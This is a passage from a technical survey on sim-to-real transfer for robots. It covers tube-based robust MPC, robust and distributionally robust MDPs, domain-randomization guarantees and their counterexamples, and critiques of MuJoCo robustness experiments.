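| 30% | 0.377 rad | 0.052 rad | 0.014 rad |

The learned bound reduced the average error by 78% compared with the fixed bound. The fixed bound still did far better than no robust term, and its error barely grew as the mass values became less accurate.

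Helwa and colleagues attribute the difference to conservatism. Their theorem seems to support this, since its bound on the final tracking error grows with the square root of ρ, but it assumes that the real mismatch is as large as ρ. If the real mismatch is smaller, the same proof gives a bound that shrinks as ρ grows, because a larger ρ also means a stiffer response to small errors. With perfect motors and continuous control, an oversized ρ would not reduce the final accuracy. The extra error in the table probably comes from effects outside the proof, such as a correction of up to 1000 rad/s² that reverses direction between one time step and the next.

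Few motors could produce such a correction, which takes 1000 N·m for a link with an inertia of 1 kg·m². Helwa and colleagues leave torque limits to future work and did not include the fixed bound in their trials on a physical UR10 arm. The comparison is also weak evidence about bounds calculated carefully from parameter ranges, because 1000 was simply a very large number.

Wullt, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators*, make a fairer comparison, in which both bounds come from the same ranges of link mass and damping. One is a constant worst case. The other depends on the motion:

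mismatch ≤ A × acceleration + B × speed + C

The size δ of the tube then follows the rule

next δ = (ρ + L) δ + A × acceleration + B × speed + C

where ρ now stands for the fraction of the error that survives one step of feedback, and L for the extra mismatch that the tracking error itself causes. The sum ρ + L must be below 1, which is again a small-gain condition. The planner chooses the motion and the tube together, so the arm can slow down near an obstacle to narrow its tube and speed up where there is room. The torque limit no longer needs a check afterwards, because the planner uses only accelerations that the motors can produce in every posture and at every allowed speed.

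A simulated industrial arm with six joints reached the goal in about the same time with either tube when uncertainty was small. As uncertainty grew, the constant tube soon left no room for planning, while the flexible tube still worked with more than three times as much uncertainty. A planner with no tube failed in every run. The flexible tube took up to 33 ms to compute, within the 40 ms limit.

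Two simplifications weaken the guarantee. Wullt and colleagues estimated A, B and C from millions of random states, and the largest value in a sample can be lower than the true maximum. They also set the error in gravity to zero, reasoning that a separate estimator can usually compensate for it, but this may well be the largest error for an arm that lifts an unknown payload.

Tracking does not necessarily improve with a narrower tube or worsen with a wider one. In *Sensitivity-Based Tube NMPC for Cooperative Aerial Structures Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), tightened limits greatly reduced the number of failures in simulations with random parameters, while the typical tracking error stayed about the same as without a tube. But a sensitivity is a slope at one set of parameter values, so a tube built from sensitivities can be too narrow when the parameter range is wide, just as the slopes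 at the nominal values gave too narrow a bound for the single joint.

The other way to avoid an oversized bound is to narrow the parameter set while the robot works. In *Provably-Safe, Online System Identification* (2025), a Kinova arm picks up dumbbells weighing close to its design limit and uses its own motion to calculate intervals guaranteed to contain their mass and inertia. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Adaptive Tube MPC*, prove that a controller for linear systems can keep all its guarantees while the parameter set shrinks and the tube narrows with it. Their method also updates the feedback gains as it learns. Earlier tube methods usually needed one set of gains that stabilizes every model in the initial set, and such gains may not exist when the initial limits are wide.

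## Proofs for policies trained on the worst case or on a random mix of simulators

Tubes and small-gain conditions need an equation of motion simple enough to bound by hand. In reinforcement learning there is often no such equation, because the policy is a neural network and the simulator is a large program. Engineers can still use the parameter limits by training the policy either against the worst dynamics within them or for average performance over many simulators.

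### The worst case, one step at a time

In an ordinary Markov decision process, let V(s) be the highest expected return from state s. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′) under P(· | s, a) ]

The usual way to solve the equation is to start from any guess and apply the right side repeatedly (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds are enough to reduce an error of 100 to 1.

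A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition distribution with a set 𝒫 and judges a policy by its worst return:

J_robust(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of J_P(π)

Suppose that 𝒫 allows a separate choice from some set 𝒫(s, a) at every state and action. The best worst-case return then satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of (average of V(s′) under p) ]

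Repeated application works here too. If two guesses for V differ by at most e at every state, their averages differ by at most e under every p, so their smallest averages over all p also differ by at most e. The error therefore still shrinks by a factor of γ each round.

The condition that allows separate choices is called *rectangularity*. It lets an imaginary adversary choose the dynamics in each state independently. A real robot's friction doesn't vary independently from state to state. Suppose a joint must get up to speed quickly and then stop before an obstacle. With high friction, it is too slow in one move out of ten but always stops in time. With low friction, it always gets up to speed but overshoots in one move out of ten. If both risks change linearly with friction, a joint with any fixed friction in this range completes at least 90% of its moves. The adversary can combine high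 friction while the joint speeds up with low friction while it stops, which reduces the completion rate to 81%. The chance of completing ten moves in a row is at least 35% with fixed friction and 12% with the adversary.

Any error in the rectangular answer is on the safe side, because the adversary could also choose the same friction everywhere. The answer is not pessimistic for a joint whose friction really varies with its position. But a policy trained against this adversary may not attempt a task that every joint in the range could do.

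### Dynamics that no robot could have

An engineer who knows only a bound on the distance between distributions can let 𝒫(s, a) be a ball, the set of all distributions within that distance of the nominal one. This set is rectangular by construction, and the minimum over it is often easy to calculate. In a total variation ball of radius δ, the worst distribution moves probability δ from the best next states to the worst state in the whole state space.

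For the earlier joint with noise of 0.5 rad/s, a ball of radius 0.0717 is enough to cover the whole range of friction, gain and payload at 2 N·m. Joints in that range are off by at most 0.09 rad/s per step, but the ball also includes a joint with a 7% chance at every step of jumping to the far end of its travel. For the earlier robot that never falls in simulation, a ball of this radius gives a robust return of 12.35 instead of 100. With noise of 0.05 rad/s, the radius has to be 0.63, and the robust return is 1.6.

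A Kullback-Leibler ball excludes any outcome that is impossible under the nominal model, but Gaussian noise makes every outcome possible. With noise of 0.05 rad/s, the ball needs a radius of 1.62 to cover the parameter range. A ball that large includes a joint for which a one-in-a-million outcome of the simulator happens 15% of the time, and another that reaches only the slowest tenth and the fastest tenth of the simulated speeds. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far probability moves, but a ball of radius 0.09 rad/s still allows a 1% chance of a 9 rad/s error.

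The benefit of this pessimism is that a guarantee based on the ball doesn't require the coverage assumption. The robust return is a valid guarantee if the real distribution lies in 𝒫(s, a) at every state and action, even if no parameter values reproduce that distribution. If none do, the radius must be large enough to include the residual mismatch.

Working directly with the parameter set Ξ excludes the impossible joints but brings back the need for coverage. It also breaks the recursion, because V(s) cannot be computed from the next states alone when a single friction value applies in every state and the worst friction value depends on what the policy does over the whole run. A separate safety cost makes the problem harder because, as *SPiDR* notes, the worst dynamics for the reward may not be the worst for the cost.

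Friction that is the same in every state gives the policy one advantage, because the robot's first few movements can reveal the friction's value. Against a rectangular adversary, experience in one state gives no information about the dynamics in another.

### Averaging over simulators

Chen and colleagues analyse domain randomization that draws one simulator at the start of each run and uses it throughout. The policy doesn't receive the simulator's identity as input, but it can use the whole history of states and actions. They assume that training finds the policy π_DR with the highest average return over the simulators. Each run lasts H steps, and rewards are not discounted. Their theorems bound the *shortfall*, the difference between the best possible return on the real robot and π_DR's return on it. All the theorems need the coverage assumption.

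Suppose some policy has a shortfall of at most C in each of M simulators. π_DR has at least as high an average return as that policy, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its total shortfall over all the simulators is at most MC. No shortfall can be negative, so π_DR's shortfall in the simulator that matches the real robot is also at most MC. The remaining step in the proofs is to design the comparison policy.

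This is easiest when the simulators are clearly different. Chen and colleagues call them δ-separated if, for any two, there is a state and action where their next-state probabilities differ by at least δ in total. The comparison policy goes to these states, discards the simulators that don't match what happens, and then follows the best policy for the remaining one. Identifying the simulator takes a limited time, so the shortfall hardly grows with the length of the run.

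Without separation, two simulators may be too similar to tell apart. Suppose that confusing them adds ε to the loss at each step and that detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² steps. The total loss is then about 1/ε. If ε is as small as 1/√H, a run of H steps ends before the policy can detect the difference, and the loss is about √H. The loss per step still shrinks as runs get longer.

| Simulators | Extra condition | Bound on the shortfall, up to a constant |
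|---|---|---|
| M, clearly different | δ-separated | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M, possibly similar | none | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many | smooth returns near the real robot | D √(d H log(HN)) / ν + Lε |

S is the number of states, and d and N measure how complicated an infinite family is. Fickinger and colleagues have since tightened the bound in the top row, which now grows with log H instead of (log H)³.

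D is the *diameter*, the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another under the fastest policy for that pair. A finite D means the robot can recover from every mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that if D is infinite, the shortfall can be proportional to H, the worst possible rate. The theory therefore doesn't cover a legged robot that falls and can't get up, because the robot can't use what it learned from the fall.

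They also prove that for some families of simulators, every policy has a shortfall of at least a constant times √(DMH), so the √H in the middle row is unavoidable, although the dependence on M and D may not be. The bound in that row is very loose as a guarantee for a particular robot. With ten simulators, a diameter of 50 steps and a constant of 1, it is below H, the largest possible shortfall, only when H exceeds about 50 million steps, or nearly six days at 100 steps a second.

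### Why memory helps

Suppose a spring returns a joint to its centre after every push, and each push that turns the joint to the right earns a reward of 1. In half of the simulators, the motor is wired in reverse. A policy without memory receives the same centre position as input before every push, so its actions can't depend on the wiring. Its total reward over 100 pushes averages 50 across the simulators, whatever actions it takes. A policy with memory can identify the wiring from the result of the first push and average 99.5.

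The memoryless policy's loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. Chen and colleagues conclude that their guarantees need both randomization and memory, and point to the recurrent neural networks that many engineers already train on randomized simulators. Such a network can in effect identify the robot while controlling it. But the theorem requires the best possible history-dependent policy, and nobody can check that a trained network is close to it.

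### Continuous parameter ranges

Friction and payload vary continuously, so a random draw never matches the real robot exactly. In the bottom row of the table, ν is the probability that a draw lands within a distance ε of the real dynamics, and L limits how fast π_DR's return changes with the dynamics within that distance. The bound divides by ν, just as it multiplied by M before, because training on an average can produce a low return on rare simulators, and the real robot may behave like one of them.

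With several parameters, ν becomes tiny. If each parameter must fall within a fifth of its range, ν is 0.0016 for four parameters and about one in ten million for ten. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the theorem on this point, because it is useful only if draws close to the real robot are reasonably common.

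The √H rate also requires that L doesn't grow with H. If a given error in friction lowers the return by a fixed amount at every step, L is proportional to H, and the engineer has to shrink ε as runs get longer, which also shrinks ν. The best choice of ε gives a shortfall of about H^0.75 for one parameter and H^0.9 for four, ignoring logarithms. If the returns aren't smooth near the real robot, the shortfall can again be proportional to H.

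### Noisy or partial sensing

Chen and colleagues let the policy observe the full state. Hu and colleagues extend the theory to linear systems in which it receives only noisy readings y:

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

y = Cx + z

Here x is the hidden state, u is the command, and w and z are Gaussian noise. The cost is quadratic in the readings and commands, and each simulator has its own matrices A, B and C. One simulator must match the real system exactly, so this result needs coverage too.

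Hu and colleagues study worst-case training instead of domain randomization. The policy minimizes its largest shortfall over the simulators, so the adversary may choose the parameters but must keep them fixed for the whole run. This is the non-rectangular problem described above, and they assume that some algorithm can solve it. The factor of M or 1/ν disappears because, if a comparison policy has a shortfall of at most C on every simulator, the policy with the smallest worst shortfall does too, including on the real robot. They prove a bound proportional to √H, apart from logarithms, and show that no policy can improve on that rate in general.

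Hidden states make the comparison policy harder to design, because the best estimate of x depends on every past reading. In a stable system, the influence of old readings fades exponentially, so the policy needs only a recent window of readings whose length grows with log H. If it used the full history, the bound would be proportional to H, which any stable controller already achieves.

The theorem requires the real system to be stable without feedback from the policy, meaning that its state decays to zero when the commands are zero. An arm joint that stays wherever it is left doesn't qualify, because its angle never decays. The same joint qualifies if a built-in position controller pulls it towards a goal angle and the policy chooses only the goal. A balancing robot would need a similar built-in controller to keep it upright.

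### Fitting the randomization range to recorded data

Recordings of the real robot can show which simulators deserve more weight. In the method that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, the simulator parameters ξ have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. An engineer chooses μ and Σ to maximize the likelihood of the recorded transitions:

sum over transitions of log [ average over ξ of P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ]

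They prove that as the amount of recorded data grows, μ converges to the real parameter values and Σ converges to zero. With enough data, the fitted distribution therefore puts more than half of its probability within any chosen distance of the real values. The division by ν in Chen and colleagues' bound for continuous ranges can then be replaced with a factor of at most 2, compared with ten million in the example with ten parameters. Both consistency theorems describe only the limit of unlimited data, so an engineer can't use them to decide how much data to collect.

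The result requires both coverage and recordings that distinguish one set of parameter values from another. For the position-controlled joint, no number of recordings made without outside torque can separate inertia, stiffness and damping, because doubling all three leaves the motion unchanged. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fit then converges to the set of distributions that explain the data equally well. Those distributions may still predict different motions when someone pushes the arm.

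Without coverage, the fit converges to the distribution over ξ that best explains the data, which may have nonzero spread. For example, if the real joint is noisier than any simulator, a wider range of gains can imitate the extra noise. The likelihood averages over ξ separately at each transition, but training keeps ξ fixed for a whole run. The policy would then be trained for a motor that is consistently strong or weak within each run, while the real motor's strength varies from step to step.

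### Three controllers from the same data

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare three ways to use experimental data in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. The system is linear with unknown matrices, the cost is quadratic, and the policy observes the state. They estimate the parameters from N experiments by least squares and draw a confidence region around the estimate. Certainty equivalence designs the controller as if the estimate were exact. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over the region. Their version of robust control minimizes the largest amount, anywhere in the region, by which the cost exceeds the best possible cost.

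One of their examples has a single state:

x′ = 1.05x + u + w

with a cost of x² + 1000u² per step. The designer doesn't know the factor 1.05 and estimates it as 1.01. Certainty equivalence then gives the feedback u = −0.042x, which multiplies the state by 1.008 at each step, so the state grows without limit. Suppose the confidence region runs from 0.92 to 1.10. A controller that fails to stabilize part of this range has an infinite average cost and an infinite worst cost, so the other two methods have to use stronger feedback.

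| Controller | Feedback | Average cost per step on the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | −0.106x | 112 |
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042x | infinite |
| Domain randomization | −0.128x | 116 |
| Robust control | −0.140x | 120 |

Robust control performs worse than randomization here because it protects against values at the edges of the range, and the true value is not at an edge.

The theorems describe the same trade-off for larger systems. With enough data, the excess cost of certainty equivalence and of randomization is at most a constant times

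trace(H F⁻¹) / N

where H measures how strongly parameter errors raise the cost and F how much one experiment reveals about the parameters. Earlier work proved that no method can beat this rate. The trace adds up the effects of errors in every direction. The bound for robust control instead takes the largest effect and multiplies it by the number of parameters, which can make it up to 18 times larger for a system with three states and three inputs. Fujinami and colleagues believe that this disadvantage is real but have not proved it.

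The bounds apply only after a *burn-in*, a minimum number of experiments. The burn-in grows with the size of P, a matrix that describes the best achievable cost and is large for systems that are hard to control. It grows as the tenth power of that size for certainty equivalence, as the eleventh for randomization, and sometimes only as the fourth for robust control. P is 112 in the one-state example, so the three factors are about 3 × 10²⁰, 4 × 10²² and 1.6 × 10⁸. These numbers are sufficient but far from necessary, so an engineer can't use them to decide how many experiments to run.

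They also rank randomization last, but it did not come last in the experiments. In 500 repetitions on a simulated system with three states, randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. Randomization also did better than certainty equivalence with little data on a simulated pendulum, but that comparison did not include robust control.

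Fujinami and colleagues can't yet prove the advantage with little data, because they can't exclude a controller that does well on average but very badly near the true parameters. Their proof covers only very narrow ranges, about 2 × 10⁻¹³ wide in the one-state example. Their bound also includes a term proportional to the variance of the range, so it stops improving unless the range narrows as data accumulate.

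All three guarantees need coverage. They assume that the real system is linear, so that the confidence region contains its parameters with high probability. A joint with stiction doesn't meet this condition. Fujinami and colleagues leave open how well randomization works when no simulator is exactly right, although they suspect that much of its success in robotics comes from such cases.

### Breaking a safety limit with an arbitrarily small error

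*SPiDR*'s three-state example, described earlier for an error of 0.01, works for any error ε up to 1/4. The robot's one real decision affects its chance of ending up in state 1, which brings a reward and a cost of 1 at every step, instead of state 2, which brings neither. The probability of reaching state 1 is

| | Every simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | ½ + ε | ½ + 2ε |
| Action 2 | ½ | ½ + ε |

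A robot that reaches state 1 pays a discounted total of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). The budget is (½ + ε) γ/(1 − γ), which action 1 exactly meets in simulation. As before, training chooses action 1, whose real cost exceeds the budget by

εγ / (1 − γ)

while action 2 would have met the budget exactly. The simulators are all identical, so it makes no difference how the engineer weights them. Memory doesn't help either, since the robot makes its only important decision before it has learned anything.

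Coverage fails in this example, and the policy would be safe only with both coverage and a worst-case limit, which must hold in every simulator. To add coverage, let ε = 0.01 and let half of the simulators match the real robot, with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.51 for actions 1 and 2. Let the other half have 0.50 and 0.49. The averages are the same as before, so training with a limit on the average cost still chooses action 1 and breaks the budget. With the worst-case limit, training chooses action 2, which is safe. In the original example, the worst-case limit changes nothing, because no simulator matches the real robot.

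The violation shrinks with the error. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, it is about 0.02% of the budget. An engineer who knew ε could avoid it by reducing the budget by εγ/(1 − γ) during training. *SPiDR* builds such a margin into training through a penalty on the cost. The necessary margin grows with the horizon. At ε = 0.01, it rises from 0.99 for γ = 0.99 to 9.99 for γ = 0.999.

### A combination lock

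In the other counterexample, the simulator is wrong in a place that the trained policy never visits. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare a single simulator with a real system whose transition distributions are all within some total variation distance of the simulated ones. They don't assume coverage, and they ask whether a policy trained in the simulator can at least serve as a starting point for learning on the robot.

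Their construction is a combination lock. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a run has 20 steps, and the robot chooses one of two actions at each step. If it chooses action 1 in each of the first 19 steps, it reaches the lock, and its last action opens the lock with probability 0.4 in the simulator and 0.6 in reality. Opening the lock earns 1. Choosing action 2 at any of those 19 steps leads to a safe path that earns 0.5. The simulator is otherwise exact.

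The best policy in the simulator takes the safe path, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. On the real robot it earns 0.1 less than it could, and it never reaches the lock, so its recordings never show the error. Adding random actions hardly helps, because even if every action is random, the robot reaches the lock only once in 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, runs. With 50 steps it would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ runs, or nine million years at half a second per run. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in their construction, direct transfer with random exploration needs a number of runs that grows as 2^H.

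Randomization can fail here even when the simulated range includes the true value. Suppose the simulated chance of opening the lock varies uniformly from 0.3 to 0.65, and the true chance is 0.6. The average is 0.475, so the trained policy still takes the safe path. Memory doesn't help because the robot can test the lock only on the last step of a run. A worst-case policy also avoids the lock because it is trained for the lowest chance, 0.3.

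The simulator does contain the information the robot needs, because it correctly models how to reach the lock. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore propose training policies in simulation to explore instead of to perform the task. In the simplified version, such a policy reaches the real lock in every run, and about a hundred runs are enough to show that the lock opens more than half the time.

They prove that this approach, combined with some random actions, finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of runs that grows polynomially with H. The theorem replaces the coverage condition with a limit on the simulator's error. For their lock, this limit is 1/(8192H), or about 0.000006 at 20 steps. The number of runs required is proportional to H¹⁶/ε⁸, where ε is now the acceptable loss of return. For a loss of 0.1, and ignoring the other factors, this is smaller than 2^H only when a run has more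 than about 140 steps.

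## Experiments in simulation with a known shift

The theorems on worst-case and randomized training assume that the trained policy is the best possible one. Nobody can check this for a neural network, so researchers test trained policies by experiment. They train a policy in one simulator and run it in a copy with different friction, mass or motor gain. Unlike an engineer with a physical robot, they know exactly how the two systems differ and can repeat the test at hundreds of settings.

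Most of these experiments use the physics engine MuJoCo and a few standard robots. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two legs and move in a vertical plane, and Ant has four. A policy's score is its total reward over a run, which depends mostly on how far the robot travels.

### Robust training as a series of ordinary problems

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) replaces the search for a worst-case policy with a method called IWOCS. IWOCS first uses domain randomization to train a default policy over the whole parameter box. It then searches the box for the friction and masses at which this policy scores lowest, and trains a specialist policy for a simulator with those values. It trains the specialist with soft actor-critic (SAC), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the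 robot's actions. IWOCS then repeats the search with a policy that combines the default and the specialist, and stops when it finds no new worst case or after three or four rounds.

Each specialist has its own model of the dynamics. The combined policy selects only from specialists whose models accurately predicted the latest state, and follows the one whose return estimate is lowest. If none qualifies, it uses the default policy.

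Zouitine and colleagues tested IWOCS on 11 tasks with two or three uncertain parameters each. They trained with ten random seeds per task and scored each policy on a grid of 100 or 1,000 parameter combinations. The main baseline was M2TD3, a 2022 method that alternates between training a policy and training an adversary. The table gives scores in thousands for the tasks with two uncertain parameters. The IWOCS scores are for the version that searches the box with a grid.

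| Training method | HalfCheetah, worst | HalfCheetah, average | Hopper, worst | Hopper, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWOCS | 3.02 | 6.28 | 3.36 | 3.74 |
| M2TD3 | 2.61 | 4.35 | 0.53 | 2.51 |
| Domain randomization (TD3) | 2.12 | 5.79 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| SAC at nominal values only | −0.2 | not given | 1.4 | not given |

IWOCS has an average worst-case score of 2.04 across the 11 tasks, on a scale where ordinary training with the TD3 algorithm scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. Two Hopper tasks and a pendulum task raise this average, and the median is 1.18.

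The Hopper result gives little evidence about worst-case search. The default policy already scored 3.35 at its worst setting, and later rounds did not improve on that in any of the ten runs. Domain randomization therefore produced the entire sixfold advantage over M2TD3. The version of domain randomization in the table did much worse, but it used TD3, and its score came from the earlier M2TD3 paper. Even SAC without robust training beat M2TD3 on this task. The choice of learning algorithm seems to have mattered more on Hopper than the choice between average and worst-case training.

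The search did help on HalfCheetah, raising the worst score from 1.57 with the default policy to about 3.0 with one or two specialists. The default policy's worst score was identical in all ten runs, so they apparently all started from the same default policy. The spread between runs therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

### Parameter ranges wider than a real robot's

The parameter ranges in these tasks come from the M2TD3 benchmark. Zouitine and colleagues publish them alongside the nominal values, and the last column here gives each range as a multiple of the nominal value.

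| Robot and parameter | Nominal | Range | Multiple of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, friction | 0.4 | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.25 to 10 |
| HalfCheetah, torso mass | 6.36 | 0.1 to 7.0 | 0.02 to 1.1 |
| Hopper, friction | 1.0 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.1 to 3 |
| Hopper, torso mass | 3.53 | 0.1 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 0.85 |
| Walker2d, friction | 0.7 | 0.1 to 4.0 | 0.14 to 5.7 |
| Ant, front left leg mass | 0.04 | 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.25 to 75 |

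These ranges are wider than an engineer's uncertainty about a real robot would be. An engineer can weigh a torso, and a payload only makes it heavier, yet most of the HalfCheetah range lies below the nominal mass. Coefficients of friction between ordinary dry surfaces are mostly below 1. *Serving Time* and Noren and colleagues both allowed for mass errors of 5% or less.

The results also depend on the extreme settings. HalfCheetah's final worst case combined a friction of 3.61, nine times the nominal value, with a torso mass of 0.1, a sixty-fourth of the nominal value. In Hopper's, the torso had a thirty-fifth of its nominal mass. A ranking of methods at such settings may not hold for errors of 10 or 20%. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the wide ranges explain why IWOCS did badly on Ant, where a nearly massless, frictionless robot moves chaotically and produces misleading training data.

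Robust control would fail on a range as wide as that of HalfCheetah's torso mass, which varies by a factor of 70. If the inertia of the single arm joint varied that much, even the best choice of model would leave a relative error of 0.97, above the maximum of 0.79 that the small-gain condition allowed for that joint.

The Hopper range has a different fault, because it leaves out the standard Hopper's nominal torso mass of 3.53. The range is supposed to make the policy robust to errors about that Hopper, but if that Hopper were the real robot, the coverage assumption would be false.

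### A ball whose radius comes from tuning

The other way to describe uncertainty is a ball of transition distributions around the nominal model. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, combine SAC with a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius δ. Their algorithm learns from a million recorded transitions of the nominal simulator and never trains in a changed one. At each step it needs the lowest average value V of the next state over all distributions in the ball, which it can calculate from nominal samples alone:

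lowest average = max over β ≥ 0 of [ −β ln( average of e^(−V/β) under P_nom ) − βδ ]

The exponential gives extra weight to next states with low values, and a smaller β makes the weighting more extreme. For example, if a simulated robot stumbles with probability 1% at each step, a ball of radius 0.2 includes a robot that stumbles with probability 12%, and a ball of radius 1 includes one that stumbles with probability 36%.

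Cui and colleagues trained DR-SAC with several radii on each of five tasks and kept the radius that gave the best overall robustness. A radius δ corresponds to a shift of σ√(2δ) in the average next state, by the earlier formula for Gaussian noise.

| Task | Radii tried | Radius kept | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 σ |
| Cartpole | 0.25 to 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.2 σ |
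| LunarLander | 0.25 to 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.7 σ |
| Reacher | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 σ |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 σ |

None of these radii comes from a limit on mass, friction or gain. Choosing them by how well the policies perform under perturbation also favours DR-SAC over ordinary SAC, which has no radius to tune. To choose a radius this way for a physical robot, an engineer would have to try several policies on it.

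The comparison with RFQI, an earlier robust method, is also uneven. RFQI uses a total variation ball, but Cui and colleagues set its radius to the same number they used for DR-SAC, which was 0.75 on Cartpole. A total variation distance of 0.75 corresponds to a shift of 2.3σ, nearly twice the shift that DR-SAC had to tolerate.

A more basic problem is that most of these simulators are deterministic. A Kullback-Leibler ball excludes outcomes that are impossible under the nominal model, so a ball around a deterministic simulator contains only that simulator, whatever the radius. In DR-SAC, the spread in next states comes from a neural network that learns to generate them and adds randomness of its own, so the size of the ball in physical units depends on that network.

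DR-SAC nonetheless did better than SAC under most changes. In LunarLander, where a small craft has to land gently, it scored 240 with engine power changed by 20%, while every other method fell below 180. With 30% less power it scored 9.8 times as much as SAC, partly because SAC's score was so low. On HalfCheetah, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 when the damping of the back leg changed by up to 50%, while SAC fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%. The scores are averages over 50 test runs, which do not show how much the results would vary if the policy were retrained.

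### Enlarging the ball during training

A large ball can stop a policy from learning anything. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start with a small Kullback-Leibler ball and enlarge it as the policy improves. Their method uses β from the formula above as the price of robustness. Raising the radius ε slightly lowers the worst-case return at a rate of

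γ/(1 − γ) × average of β

After each round of training, the algorithm changes the radius in proportion to

2α(1 − ε) − γ/(1 − γ) × average of β

The first term raises the radius towards its target of 1, and the second limits the increase while robustness greatly reduces performance. The two balance at a radius below 1 that depends on α, a constant the experimenter chooses. Satheesh and colleagues justify the target only by noting that it covers a wide range of perturbations. A radius of 1 would be too small for the single joint with noise of 0.05 rad/s, whose parameter limits required a radius of 1.62.

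They tested the method with three learning algorithms on four robots, with five seeds each. For the test, they randomly scaled each physical parameter by up to 10% from its nominal value in the mildest case and up to 50% in the harshest. These shifts are much closer to an engineer's uncertainty about the parameters than the IWOCS ranges are. The table shows some of the average scores for SAC and PPO, another standard algorithm.

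| Training | Walker2d (PPO), 10% | Walker2d (PPO), 50% | Hopper (PPO), 10% | Hopper (PPO), 50% | HalfCheetah (SAC), 10% | HalfCheetah (SAC), 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,625 | 611 | 1,083 | 416 | 8,130 | 2,192 |
| Fixed radius of 1 | 477 | 293 | 529 | 267 | 8,067 | 2,193 |
| Growing radius | 2,015 | 636 | 1,280 | 474 | 8,666 | 2,642 |

With PPO, a fixed radius lowered Walker2d's score by 71% and Hopper's by 51% at the mildest shift, and the ordinary policies still did better at the harshest shift. With SAC on HalfCheetah, the fixed radius made almost no difference, perhaps because the simulator has no noise for the ball to enlarge.

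The growing radius gave the highest score in every column, but on Walker2d its policy lost 68% of its score between the mildest and harshest shifts, compared with 62% for ordinary training and 39% for the fixed radius. The growing-radius policy scores higher under a large shift mainly because it starts from a higher score. Its lead at the harshest shift, 636 to 611, is also well within the margin of error.

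### What robustness costs near the nominal parameters

Policies trained with a growing radius often scored higher than ordinarily trained ones during training, before any test shift. Even perfect robust training could only match or lower the score of the best policy for the nominal simulator, so ordinary training had evidently not found that policy. Satheesh and colleagues suggest that the worst-case objective improves exploration and keeps the policy from fitting the deterministic simulator too closely. If so, some of the gain comes from better training, and a longer run or a different learning algorithm might also produce it.

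M2TD3 on HalfCheetah shows the expected trade-off more clearly. Compared with domain randomization, it raised the worst score by 23% but lowered the average over the parameter box by 25%. On Walker2d with two uncertain parameters, M2TD3 beat domain randomization on both measures. IWOCS beat both methods on both measures on HalfCheetah, so neither had reached the point where improving the worst case requires lowering the average return.

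Zouitine and colleagues do not report nominal scores for their robust policies, and the average over the box is only a rough substitute. In the *DR-SAC* study, every method reached Cartpole's maximum score of 500 at nominal values. Robustness therefore caused no measurable drop in nominal performance on that task, but a drop can go undetected when the score has a maximum.

Neither of the two studies that use a ball compares it with parameter randomization. Satheesh and colleagues include a baseline called domain randomization, but it randomizes the ball's radius and leaves the physics unchanged. Cui and colleagues compare DR-SAC only with other methods that learn from the same recorded data. An engineer who knows the limits on friction and payload therefore cannot learn from these experiments whether a ball is better than varying those quantities in training.

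### When the test parameters leave the training range

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues trained policies with gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between 0.3 and 1.7, presumably as multiples of their usual values. They tested the policies outside that range, with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The simulated robots were a point-like vehicle and a car, which had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or circle an area without entering unsafe regions.

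Their policy does not receive the parameter values. It estimates the dynamics from recent movements by writing the next state as

s′ ≈ b₁ g₁(s, a) + b₂ g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

where the functions g are neural networks trained beforehand, and the coefficients b come from a least-squares fit to the latest transitions. The policy receives these coefficients along with the state. When the robot is close to an obstacle, a *shield* samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. It then chooses among the actions whose predicted safety margin is larger than an allowance for prediction error. If no action passes, it takes the one with the best margin.

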